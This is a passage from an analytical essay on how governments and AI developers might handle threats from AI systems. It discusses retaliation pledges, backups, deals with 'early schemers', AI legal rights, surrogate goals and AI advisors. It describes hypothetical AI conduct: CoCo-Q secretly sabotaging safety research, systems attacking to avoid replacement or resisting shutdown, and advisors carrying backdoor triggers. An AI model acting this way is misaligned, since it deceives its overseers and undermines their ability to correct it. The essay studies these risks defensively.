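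A system that copies itself can put copies in the countries that made the pledge. Retaliating might then mean Germany destroying data centres in France, and each government would have to trust the others to shut down machines on their own territory. The pledge still helps if it commits every member to shut down the machines within its borders, because the system then has fewer places to run.

A system that acts first can strike all the members at once, or make its attack look like the work of one of them. As in RAND's exercise, officials may not know at first whom to blame, so a pledge to retaliate quickly against whoever seems responsible could start a war with the wrong party. Promises to share evidence, isolate suspect machines and refuse separate deals would be safer, since they do little harm if the first suspicion is wrong.

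### Reserves and backups

Reserves and backups deter by denial. *Iran strikes AWS infra* (The Indian Express) reports that after drones damaged Amazon's data centres, the company advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other regions. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers lost data permanently. A company with a complete copy elsewhere would have kept its records, though it would still have lost some time and money.

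The same approach can protect people from physical threats. Stores of food and medicine, local generators, and water systems that staff can run by hand all reduce the harm from an attack. Suppose an attack on the power grid would kill 100,000 people, and emergency supplies would cut that to 20,000. Suppose also that the government thinks complying with a demand would lower the chance of the attack by 50 percentage points. With the supplies, the most harm it should accept from this demand and later ones falls from the equivalent of 50,000 deaths to 10,000.

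Unlike the other devices, reserves don't require anyone to identify the attacker, believe a promise or decide to retaliate. They also help when the adversary wants to do the harm anyway and perhaps no counterthreat could prevent it. Their main limit is H. A store of food can get a country through a year without harvests, but it is little use against an adversary that intends to take the land permanently.

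A system that can copy itself can attack many places at once, so reserves that depend on help from the next city or country may fail together. If it can act first, it might corrupt its victims' backups for months before making a demand. Defenders therefore need to keep some backups offline, keep older versions as well as recent ones, and regularly test whether they can restore them. The system could also choose a harm that nobody has prepared for, but searching for one might give people time to notice it.

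A state that could easily survive a rival's retaliation has less reason to avoid provoking it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their AI projects exposed. This objection to protection applies much less to food, medicine and hospital records. Safeguarding these protects people without making a dangerous AI project any harder to stop, and a population that can manage for a while without its data centres is in a better position to switch them off.

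## Deals made in advance and surrogate goals

People can also lower the danger without retaliating or building stronger defences. They could offer an AI system something it wants before it can threaten anyone, or change what their own AI agents care about so that a threat does no damage even if carried out.

### An offer to an early system

The most detailed plan for such an offer is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when their developers can't trust them. Schemers are AI systems that secretly work towards their own goals while appearing to cooperate, and early schemers are those with no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control over the future.

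Redwood's example is CoCo-Q, a fictional system that writes all of an AI company's software in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to take over but knows it can't. It mostly does its job but occasionally sabotages safety research that might expose it or change its goals, and nobody notices. In December the company deploys a more capable system, CoCo-R, whose deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q may gain nothing from the takeover, because CoCo-R may have different goals and no reason to reward its predecessor. Redwood tentatively compares CoCo-Q to someone who betrays a besieged city and hopes the conquering army will be grateful.

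The company could have offered CoCo-Q a deal in which it would donate money to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to further CoCo-Q's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check that CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal. CoCo-Q could then spend it on anything harmless, such as a cause it cared about or computing power to run copies of itself.

In return, CoCo-Q would stop its sabotage, share its best research ideas, report the security holes it had found and show the company how it had been deceiving people. The company would then have good reason not to deploy CoCo-R, the system that could actually threaten everyone. People can also fairly easily offer CoCo-Q a better deal than CoCo-R can, because CoCo-R doesn't exist yet and can't negotiate.

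### Why each side might doubt the other

Opening negotiations is risky for CoCo-Q, because by default it forgets the conversation while the company keeps a record. The company could listen to CoCo-Q's confession, retrain it and pay nothing, and CoCo-Q couldn't sue, because an AI system isn't a legal person. The foundation helps because CoCo-Q then has to rely more on the trustees than on the company.

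Developers also often test AI systems in invented situations, so a real offer can look just like another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for companies to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag, and to compensate systems they have deceived in safety tests. A company could also offer more to make up for CoCo-Q's doubts, but Redwood warns that an implausibly generous offer would be harder to believe.

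The company also has doubts, because CoCo-Q might confess to something minor and hide something worse. Redwood would pay immediately for help that people can check right away, and pay the rest years later, when better tools might reveal what CoCo-Q had really been doing. This delay gives CoCo-Q a stake in people staying in control, because otherwise it might never get the money.

The deal also has to bind copies of CoCo-Q that took no part in the negotiation. Redwood suggests training the system on documents about the deal, but says it is unclear how well this would work. Another system might agree to a deal without having schemed, perhaps because its training data included articles about such deals.

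There is little evidence so far about how AI systems respond to such deals. Transformer reports an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that an offer can affect what a model does, but Claude 3 Opus was not a strategic schemer with much to lose by confessing.

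### The right to trade

CoCo-Q needs a foundation because it can't own anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should instead let highly capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who damage them, as corporations already can.

AI companies currently own their systems and may delete them. If one system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has good reason to switch. The first system can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack before the company replaces it. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs.

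| | AI system attacks | AI system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening to punish the system adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down is hard to believe, because people would gain by breaking their word. The two sides also can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no court to hear the case.

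A court can enforce small trades, though, such as some computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 available from a surprise attack, and they can go on trading.

This calculation gives future trades the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the system than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. An impatient system would still attack, as in Thompson's model.

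Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome after the law changes, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, holding back is the better choice only if the chance of the other side attacking is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,100, that limit falls to about 9%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

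Trade seems to reduce violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had similar abilities and could keep benefiting from each other, which may not be true of people and a much more capable AI system.

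Rights could also make the danger worse, because a system with property could buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would let the law stop recognising a system's contracts and property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. For this to work, someone would have to notice what the system was buying and enforce the rule while people still could.

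### Whether payment encourages blackmail

Critics object that such deals reward the ability to do harm. If a dangerous system gets a foundation and a harmless one gets nothing, any system that learns of this has a reason to seem dangerous. Blackmail would become more credible, because a system that expected people to give in would gain more from a reputation for carrying out its threats. The systems best at manipulating people might also get the best terms, especially if individual researchers began to negotiate on their own.

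The reply is that an offer differs from a concession. When Bob pays Alice not to press her button, he is paying to avoid a harm she threatened only to get paid. CoCo-Q's company would be buying research and information on terms it had set before anyone demanded anything.

This reply doesn't cover the whole deal, since CoCo-Q also agrees to stop its sabotage. Judged against the practical default, paying it to stop isn't giving in to extortion, because CoCo-Q would sabotage safety research to protect its goals even with no hope of payment. But later systems may learn what CoCo-Q received, and one of them could start sabotaging research to sell its cooperation. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might encourage a system to scheme and keep the evidence.

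Money in escrow can reduce this temptation. Suppose a system secretly creates a security hole and then reports it for $5,000. If inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering the trick, and the system would then forfeit the reward and $20,000 in escrow, it loses $2,500 on average. A system clever enough to cut that chance to 10% gains $2,500 on average. The safeguard gets weaker as systems become more capable.

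It would also help to base payment on the value of the assistance and to reward systems that had never schemed. Redwood is inclined to pay only systems that really are scheming and can help, though it also considers paying others. Paying only schemers costs less, but it gives the next system more reason to scheme.

### When a deal comes too late

A system will prefer to act alone if it expects to gain more that way. Suppose it thinks it has probability *q* of taking control of everything and probability *k* of actually receiving what people promise. If it values twice the resources twice as much, and gets nothing from a failed takeover, it will accept a deal only if its share of everything is greater than

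**q ÷ k.**

The table assumes that it thinks people have a 50% chance of keeping their promise.

| Its chance of taking control | The share people must offer |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 2% |
| 10% | More than 20% |
| 40% | More than 80% |
| 60% | No share is enough |

This is why Redwood focuses on early systems. A powerful system that always wanted more would ignore the offer and try to take over, but one with modest wants might stay open to a deal for longer. If 1% of all resources would satisfy it 90% as much as having everything, it would accept the 1% if its chance of taking control was below 45%.

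Salib and Goldstein likewise expect rights to work only for systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without a deal, while the strongest could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would have no use for human work. Like Thompson, they rely on comparative advantage, so they think a system would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, unless it competed with people for scarce energy. It would also have to win before people could destroy what it wanted.

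A deal may break down before the system stops needing people. The peaceful outcome that Salib and Goldstein describe requires that neither side knows which trade will be the last. If a system can predict when robots will replace its human workers, it can plan to attack then, and people who make the same prediction have a reason to attack first.

### How a surrogate goal works

A deal is meant to give a system less reason to make threats, while a surrogate goal reduces the damage if someone makes one anyway. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working there. Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

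*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice wants Bob out of the local market.

1. Without a surrogate goal, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws.
2. Bob makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as it does about her spending $100 on the adverts.
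3. Alice now threatens to burn $100 of her own money, and the agent responds exactly as it would have responded to the threat of adverts.
4. If the agent withdraws, Alice gets what she wanted. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she has $100 less and Bob is unharmed.

Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000, and the market is worth $400 to Alice and $400 to Bob. The agent gives in 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses.

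| | Alice threatens to run adverts | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | Alice gains $400, Bob loses $400 | Alice gains $400, Bob loses $400 |
| Agent refuses | Alice loses $100, Bob loses $1,000 | Alice loses $100, Bob loses nothing |
| Average | Alice gains $200, Bob loses $640 | Alice gains $200, Bob loses $240 |

Alice does equally well in both columns, so she has no reason to object. A policy of refusal or a counterthreat would leave her worse off, and she might punish Bob for adopting it. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong his position is, as he would if he paid her a fixed sum to leave him alone. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, however the bargaining turns out.

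The agent must keep giving in 60% of the time. Bob knows that burnt money can't hurt him, so he will be tempted to tell the agent to ignore the new threat. If Alice suspects that he has done so, she will go back to threatening him with adverts. The change therefore works only if she believes that the agent really cares about the burnt money.

Bob still loses the market whenever the agent gives in, and Alice still profits from extortion. In the inequality, a surrogate goal removes H for Bob but leaves D and F unchanged.

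### Choosing the goal

The surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent from its ordinary work. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests making the agent care about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, which is unlikely to exist unless somebody makes one as a threat. He would let the agent's concern grow with the sphere's size, so that a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes could threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

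If Bob's agent cares equally about the original threat and the harmless surrogate, Alice has no reason to choose the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal and makes the original threat to run adverts, the agent will refuse more often than Bob wanted.

Alice may also know something Bob doesn't, such as that a friend at a newspaper will let her run the adverts for $80. She will then prefer that threat to burning $100. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this kind of uncertainty, including hidden damage to the threatener's reputation. Bob could make the agent give in more readily to threats of burning money, but then he would lose the market more often.

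It is also hard to make a surrogate goal believable without letting it interfere with anything. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually infer what an agent cares about from what it does. An agent that never spends anything to prevent platinum spheres gives little sign of caring about them, but spending money on this wastes its owner's resources. Baumann hopes that developers could avoid this problem by building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

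### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. They compared four methods:

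- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they gave the model further training on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** a program asked the model whether somebody was threatening to burn their own money. If so, it had the model rewrite this as the ordinary threat, and then asked for a response in a separate conversation.
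- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation:** this was the same, except that they trained a model specially for the rewriting step.

The separate conversation matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in.

They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one. They measured error as the average squared difference between the two probabilities, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

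They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it. A good method should leave the model's choices in these scenarios unchanged.

| Method | Error in responding to surrogate threats | Change in choices when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | By far the largest | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Smallest | About 9% |
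| Three-step scaffolding | Slightly larger than fine-tuning | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation also did better than prompting. Fine-tuning and three-step scaffolding did not detectably change how models responded to ordinary threats, and they reduced performance on tests of general ability little or not at all. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Three-step scaffolding seems the best choice overall, since it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had smaller side effects.

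The models are old, however. Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. With three-step scaffolding, GPT-3.5 gave usable answers in just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt much better.

The researchers also had to adjust the basic instructions, because in early trials some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in even to pointless ones. The experiments covered only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The agent could only give in or refuse, whereas real targets might call the police or run adverts of their own. The equivalent response to a surrogate threat is less clear.

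### Against a far stronger adversary

A very capable adversary might find it easier than Alice would to check that a surrogate goal is real. Baumann suggests it could run an accurate simulation of the agent. But it could also find out whether Bob can overrule the agent. If he can, the adversary should threaten something Bob cares about instead.

A surrogate threat should also cost about as much to carry out as the original one. Suppose an adversary could black out a city for one cent, and the surrogate threat is to burn money. The agent would then have to fear the burning of one cent as much as a blackout, so anyone with a cent could extort it. The agent could respond only to threateners capable of causing a blackout, but then it would have to work out which threateners were bluffing.

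The adversary may ignore the surrogate goal. If it would gain from causing the blackout anyway, it has no reason to burn money instead. If it wants to frighten other governments, a blackout will do that better than burning money. It could also threaten to do both, to put more pressure on the agent. In all these cases the original harm is still possible, but Bob is no worse off than before as long as his agent responds to ordinary threats as it always did.

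A human population can't adopt a surrogate goal for itself. Baumann doubts that people could easily change what they care about deliberately, though he thinks a whole society might teach the next generation to care about something fairly arbitrary. He cautiously compares this to people's anger when someone burns a flag or a holy book. If a government announced that it considered the making of a platinum sphere as bad as the loss of a city, no adversary would believe it, and voters would be unlikely to agree to give up anything important to stop a sphere from being made.

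People could instead let an AI agent with a surrogate goal negotiate for them, and give up the power to overrule it. That might be reasonable when companies' agents are bargaining over money, because the companies can survive a bad settlement. It would be reckless if the adversary wanted control of the world's data centres. The agent might hand over the data centres to stop someone making a platinum sphere, and nobody could take them back.

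## What an AI advisor should do for the threatened side

An AI system can help people answer a threat without negotiating for them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman argued that AI could help governments most with questions that officials now settle by subjective judgement, such as what another country's leaders intend. An AI advisor could read every message and redo its calculations whenever the facts changed, while people kept the power to decide.

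### From the first message to the reply

The advisor should first check the threatener's claim. It can look for signs that the threatener has the claimed capability, compare the message with known frauds and suggest a test that a bluffer would fail. In the JadePuffer attack, an advisor that recognised the Bitcoin address as a standard example from documentation could have warned the victim not to send money there.

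The advisor should then estimate p_r, p_c, H, D and F, giving a range for each. It will estimate some of them better than others. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden expects the best way to train AI forecasters to depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. For events a day or so ahead, AI systems can write and check huge numbers of practice questions, so developers can train them directly on the results. For events 1 to 12 months ahead, there are fewer results, but developers can still learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year, they have to rely on human feedback, guided by what worked over shorter periods.

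The advisor is likely to be least reliable about F, because F may depend on what the threatener does for years, not just on whether it acts when a deadline passes tomorrow. F matters most when a concession would make the adversary stronger. The advisor's short-range estimates may also be poor if the threat is unlike anything in its training. Shulman points out that the world has only one history, so there are few independent examples of large events to learn from.

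Before anyone compares paying with refusing, the advisor should look for options the target has missed. In December 2023 the FBI had a tool that could unlock files encrypted by the BlackCat gang. According to the Justice Department, the FBI and its partners offered it to hundreds of victims and saved them about $99 million in ransoms. A company that hadn't heard of the tool might have paid the ransom when it could have recovered its files for free.

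Modelling the adversary means asking what it would do if it had no hope of a concession, what it would lose by carrying out the threat, and who else it wants to impress. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models might one day predict an adversary's moves, but warns that interpreting its intentions takes human insight and empathy. Empathy helps less if the adversary is an AI system with unfamiliar motives. The officials may then need the advisor's guess more than usual but be less able to check it.

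Other governments may have received the same demand. The governments' AI advisors could compare messages within minutes and expose a threatener that had falsely told each government that the others were complying. Governments that don't want to reveal their plans could agree beforehand to share the demands they receive but not their replies.

The advisor can also draft replies and check what each one reveals. For example, a target who asks for three more days "to arrange payment" shows the threatener that they intend to pay. A person should approve and send the message.

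Finally, someone has to record who decided what. Shulman thinks that officials often act to avoid blame, and that honest AI advice would protect those who did the sensible thing. His example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when local officials in Wuhan may have tried to keep bad news from their superiors. An AI advisor that recommended raising the alarm would have protected them from blame for doing so. But a minister could also use an advisor to avoid blame for giving in to a threat, so the record should show the advisor's estimates, the gaps in its information and which person made the choice.

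### A brief for an invented ultimatum

Suppose a government receives a message at nine on Monday morning, apparently from AI agents running on stolen computers. They threaten to shut down the country's water-treatment plants at nine on Wednesday unless the government gives them control of a public data centre. Engineers have found unfamiliar software at two plants.

The advisor's brief might begin with this table, in billions of dollars. Ministers have already decided what value to put on illness and death.

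| Quantity | Best estimate | Range | Advice across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_r | 30% (60% that they can, 50% that they would) | 20% to 50% | Refuse |
| p_c | 10% | 5% to 20% | Refuse |
| H | 40 | 20 to 80 | Refuse |
| D | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | Refuse |
| F | 20 | 5 to 60 | Comply if below 7, otherwise refuse |

Complying would prevent an expected loss of (0.3 − 0.1) × 40 = 8, but it would cause a loss of 1 + 20 = 21, so the government should refuse. F is the only quantity that could reverse this advice if it alone changed. Changing two other quantities together could also reverse it. If p_r were 50% and H were 80, complying would prevent an expected loss of 32, which is more than 21.

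The advisor has also found a third option. Crews could switch the plants to manual operation within 30 hours, at a cost of 0.2. This would cut H from 40 to 8.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Comply | 25 |
| Refuse and do nothing else | 12 |
| Refuse and send the crews | 2.6 |

The advice is to send the crews at once and refuse the demand. The draft reply acknowledges the message and promises nothing. It doesn't mention the crews, because the agents might attack early if they knew about them.

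Once the crews have finished, complying wouldn't be justified even if the threat were proved real, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Ministers should therefore find out whether the crews can finish in time, rather than spend two days arguing about whether the agents are bluffing. If the crews can't, H goes back to 40 and the decision depends on F again. The next step would be to ask what the agents could do with the data centre. If engineers could cut it off from outside networks and keep an off-switch that the agents couldn't disable, F might fall below 7, and the advice would change.

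The estimate of 20 for F is little better than a guess. The brief is still useful because it gives a course of action that doesn't depend on that estimate.

### What to settle beforehand

The crews can help only if the plants still have manual controls and someone knows how to use them. An advisor could look for gaps like these in peacetime and help run drills. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi (2025) expects advances in AI to bring higher-stakes decisions and less time to make them, so preparation may become more important.

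Ministers should choose a policy before any threat arrives. The advisor can help them estimate how often threateners would target a government known to give in and one known to refuse, and show them what each policy would require in the worst case. Finnveden notes that people may be more willing to invest in new ways of finding the truth before they learn that the results will contradict them. Similarly, ministers may find it easier to agree on a policy while nobody knows whose city will be at risk.

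The policy should name who may speak to a threatener, who may approve a concession, and who takes over if those people are dead or unreachable. Officials should also agree on code words so they can recognise each other.

Officials also need practice disagreeing with the advisor, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is good reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce this bias. The two groups probably differ in more than their training, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that training helps. Drills could include some deliberately bad advice to test whether anyone objects.

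### Obedience and commitment

Suppose the government's policy is never to give up a data centre. At eight on Wednesday morning the crews are behind schedule, and a frightened minister tells the advisor to arrange the handover. If the advisor obeys, the policy offers little protection, because the agents can get around it by frightening a minister. If the advisor refuses, an AI will be overruling the government on a matter of life and death.

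AI safety researchers usually want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. In the discussion of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, Wei Dai argued that this deference is a disadvantage. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and an AI system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands its users' real goals and pursues them directly. The disadvantage is greater if hostile systems are looking for mistakes to exploit.

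Christiano replied that an AI system can serve a user without being limited to narrow instructions such as "start a car company". She could ask it to make money that stays under her control, or to gain influence that she can decide how to use later. The system could then use strategies as good as a rival's. Christiano also meant that the system should serve the preferences the user would have on reflection, which may differ from what she says in the moment. An advisor built on this idea might remind the panicking minister of what she decided last year and ask what has changed.

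Dai worried that an AI system acting on someone's reflective preferences could ignore her actual orders. For instance, it might resist a shutdown because it believed she would want it to keep running if she thought about it properly. Christiano answered that a system that understood people well enough should usually be right about such things, but the two did not reach agreement. His answer doesn't much help someone who can't tell whether the system she is using understands people that well or shares her goals.

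Threats add a difficulty that reflection may not solve. As the dispute over functional decision theory showed, the minister could favour refusing before a threat arrives and complying afterwards, and be calm both times. The advisor therefore needs her to say in advance whether she means the policy of refusing to bind her even after it has failed to prevent a threat.

### Advice, delay or a fixed mandate

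In the simplest arrangement, the advisor gives advice that people are free to ignore. This limits the damage if the advisor is wrong or disloyal. But it gives the adversary no new reason to believe the target will refuse to give in, so the adversary can still gain by frightening the decision-makers.

A compulsory delay before any concession leaves a threatener less to gain from causing panic. Suppose Bob would pay Alice 60% of the time if he answered at once, but only 25% of the time after a day's thought. Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. On average, threatening him gains her $400 without the delay and loses her $125 with it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* likewise notes that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down so that calmer judgment can prevail.

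The case against a delay is that the threatener chooses the deadline. If Alice gives Bob an hour, waiting a day amounts to refusing, even if he should have given in. A system that thinks much faster than people can also use the day better than they can, perhaps by finding a way around their defences or frightening them further.

A third possibility is to give an AI negotiator a fixed mandate, such as permission to offer up to $50 million but no computing power. If the minister can't change the mandate, threatening her achieves nothing. But the people who wrote it may not have foreseen the demand, and an adversary that learns the limit will ask for exactly $50 million.

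The negotiator would also have to resist attempts to rewrite its instructions. Shulman thinks military AI systems should reject illegal orders, but he points out that this gives no protection if someone can illegally reprogram them. He suggests requiring broad support, such as a supermajority, to set or change the rules. Under that requirement, a minister acting alone couldn't overrule the negotiator. If its mandate turned out to be disastrous, she might have to persuade hundreds of legislators before the deadline.

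Governments can avoid some of this conflict by keeping the commitment outside the AI system. If several officials share control of a data centre, the minister can't give in alone even if the advisor obeys every lawful instruction, so nobody has to build an AI system that defies its owners. The adversary can still threaten all the officials, but that is harder than threatening one. A fixed mandate seems more suitable for demands for money, where a mistake is usually survivable. For demands for control of data centres or weapons, it seems safer to require a delay and several people's approval, and to have the AI system only give advice.

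### An advisor weaker than its opponent

All these arrangements assume the advice is worth having. Dai compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. He might see that it was getting into better positions, but he could respond only by handing every move to his own AI system. If that system is also weaker than the opponent, it will lose too. Similarly, an advisor weaker than the adversary could prepare the government for the wrong attack in a crisis.

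Dai also suggested a way to exploit an AI system's beliefs in a negotiation. The hostile system looks for a claim that the other system can't check with its owners and that, if true, would make the hostile side likely to win a war. It treats the claim as probable, waits for the other system to do the same, and then proposes a one-sided deal. Christiano wasn't sure this would work, because he didn't expect a good AI system to copy its rivals' beliefs. It would still be sensible for advisors to mark any estimate that depends on something the adversary said or did.

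More computing power could narrow the gap. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over more research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for judging what is true. Governments could reserve computing power for this, but doing so won't close the gap if the adversary has more.

Measures that don't depend on predicting the adversary's best move are the safer choice. Manual controls at the water plants help against many kinds of malicious software, including kinds the advisor has never considered. They don't help if the adversary attacks something else, so the advisor should give extra weight to preparations that protect against several kinds of harm.

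### An advisor the adversary can simulate

An adversary with a copy of the advisor could show it the planned threat and read the advice before sending anything. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can accept a lower payoff to find out what the other will do.

In their main example, an investor with $100,000 is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system is honest, the two sides split a profit of $50,000. If it isn't, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without a way to check, the investor declines. If she can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sealed environment and see whether it will steal, there is a stable outcome in which she runs this test five times out of six and the company makes the system dishonest only 7% of the time. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains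 $25,000.

Simulation isn't always so helpful. Kovařík and colleagues show that it benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In some games of commitment it benefits only the player being simulated. It can also harm both players when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

These results depend on the simulator always making its best reply to what it learns, which means it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. This assumption matters a great deal for extortion, because it would fail for an adversary that had bound itself to punish refusals.

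Secrecy is a partial remedy. The target can guard the advisor's code and withhold recent facts, such as how far the crews have got, from the adversary. Without these facts, the adversary's copy of the advisor may give different advice.

Another remedy is to add a random element after the threat arrives, a possibility that *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies. Suppose refusing would cost the target 45 on average, complying would end the matter, and the adversary can carry out its threat for nothing. If the adversary knows that the target will pay anything up to 45, it demands almost 45. But if the target draws its limit at random, with every amount from 0 to 45 equally likely, the adversary expects to gain most by demanding 22.5, which the target accepts half the time. The target's average loss falls from almost 45 to about 34. As with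 Samin's rule, the target must sometimes refuse a demand that would be cheaper to accept, here half the time.

### Advisors that share their errors

A government could consult several AI advisors, but this helps less if they make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

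If three advisors' errors are equally large and have this correlation, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes. An advisor with the same bias might overestimate the chance that a threatener would act, though the bias could raise its estimates of both p_r and p_c.

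Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither has any systematic bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models may appear to agree too much because the same questions are hard for all of them. The models behind Spiro's figure are also old by now, and they answered from a title and a short background description.

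Developers could try to make advisors fail in different ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how far the shared errors of individually accurate predictors can be limited. This is easier because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular cases. For now, including people is a simpler remedy. The combined human forecasts in Spiro's study had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. Newer models may have narrowed this difference, but human judgement would still be useful if people and models made mistakes on different questions.

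Choosing advisors from different companies won't help if the advisors all lean towards the same response. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran simulated nuclear crises with models from three companies, and none of the models ever chose accommodation.

### An advisor with aims of its own

Human advisors have betrayed their clients in this kind of negotiation. Angelo Martino worked as a ransomware negotiator for DigitalMint in 2023, and his clients thought they were paying for help in keeping the ransom down. The Hacker News (2026) reports that he secretly told the BlackCat gang their negotiating positions and insurance limits. CyberScoop puts the ransoms he helped extort from five victims at $75.3 million.

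An AI advisor could do the same for its developer, for a government that had tampered with it, or for its own purposes. Shulman warns that a model might behave normally until it receives a secret signal and then change sides. Buyers can't easily rule this out, since even national security agencies can't find every flaw in a large commercial program. His remedies include better methods of detecting such triggers, extra training to weaken them, and having several systems vote. Voting is less useful if all the systems contain the same trigger.

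He also proposes that people trusted by each political faction help build or audit the models. If rival groups train their own systems for accuracy and get the same answer, people have more reason to believe it. The hardest case he describes is a country that is behind in AI and can't build an equally good advisor. The leading country may refuse to let it inspect one, because handing over the model would give away the advantage the two are bargaining over.

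Finnveden would test whether people can detect bad advice. Researchers would make the advisor as accurate as possible in some trials and subtly misleading in others, then see whether the people it advised noticed. If the misled people ended up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI system could mislead us too. He adds that such a system could probably mislead us even with short-range forecasts, where it has a good record, if it could recognise a rare, high-stakes situation. An ultimatum is such a situation, so years of accurate forecasts about ordinary events would not be enough to show that the advice was honest.

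A government can also limit what a disloyal advisor could reveal. The system that drafts replies doesn't need access to the most ministers would concede, just as Martino could have negotiated without knowing his clients' insurance limits. A separate system with no outside connection could do the calculations that depend on that information. This makes the advice slower and the drafts less well informed, but a traitor on the negotiating team would have less information to sell.

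## How AI models have behaved when threats are made

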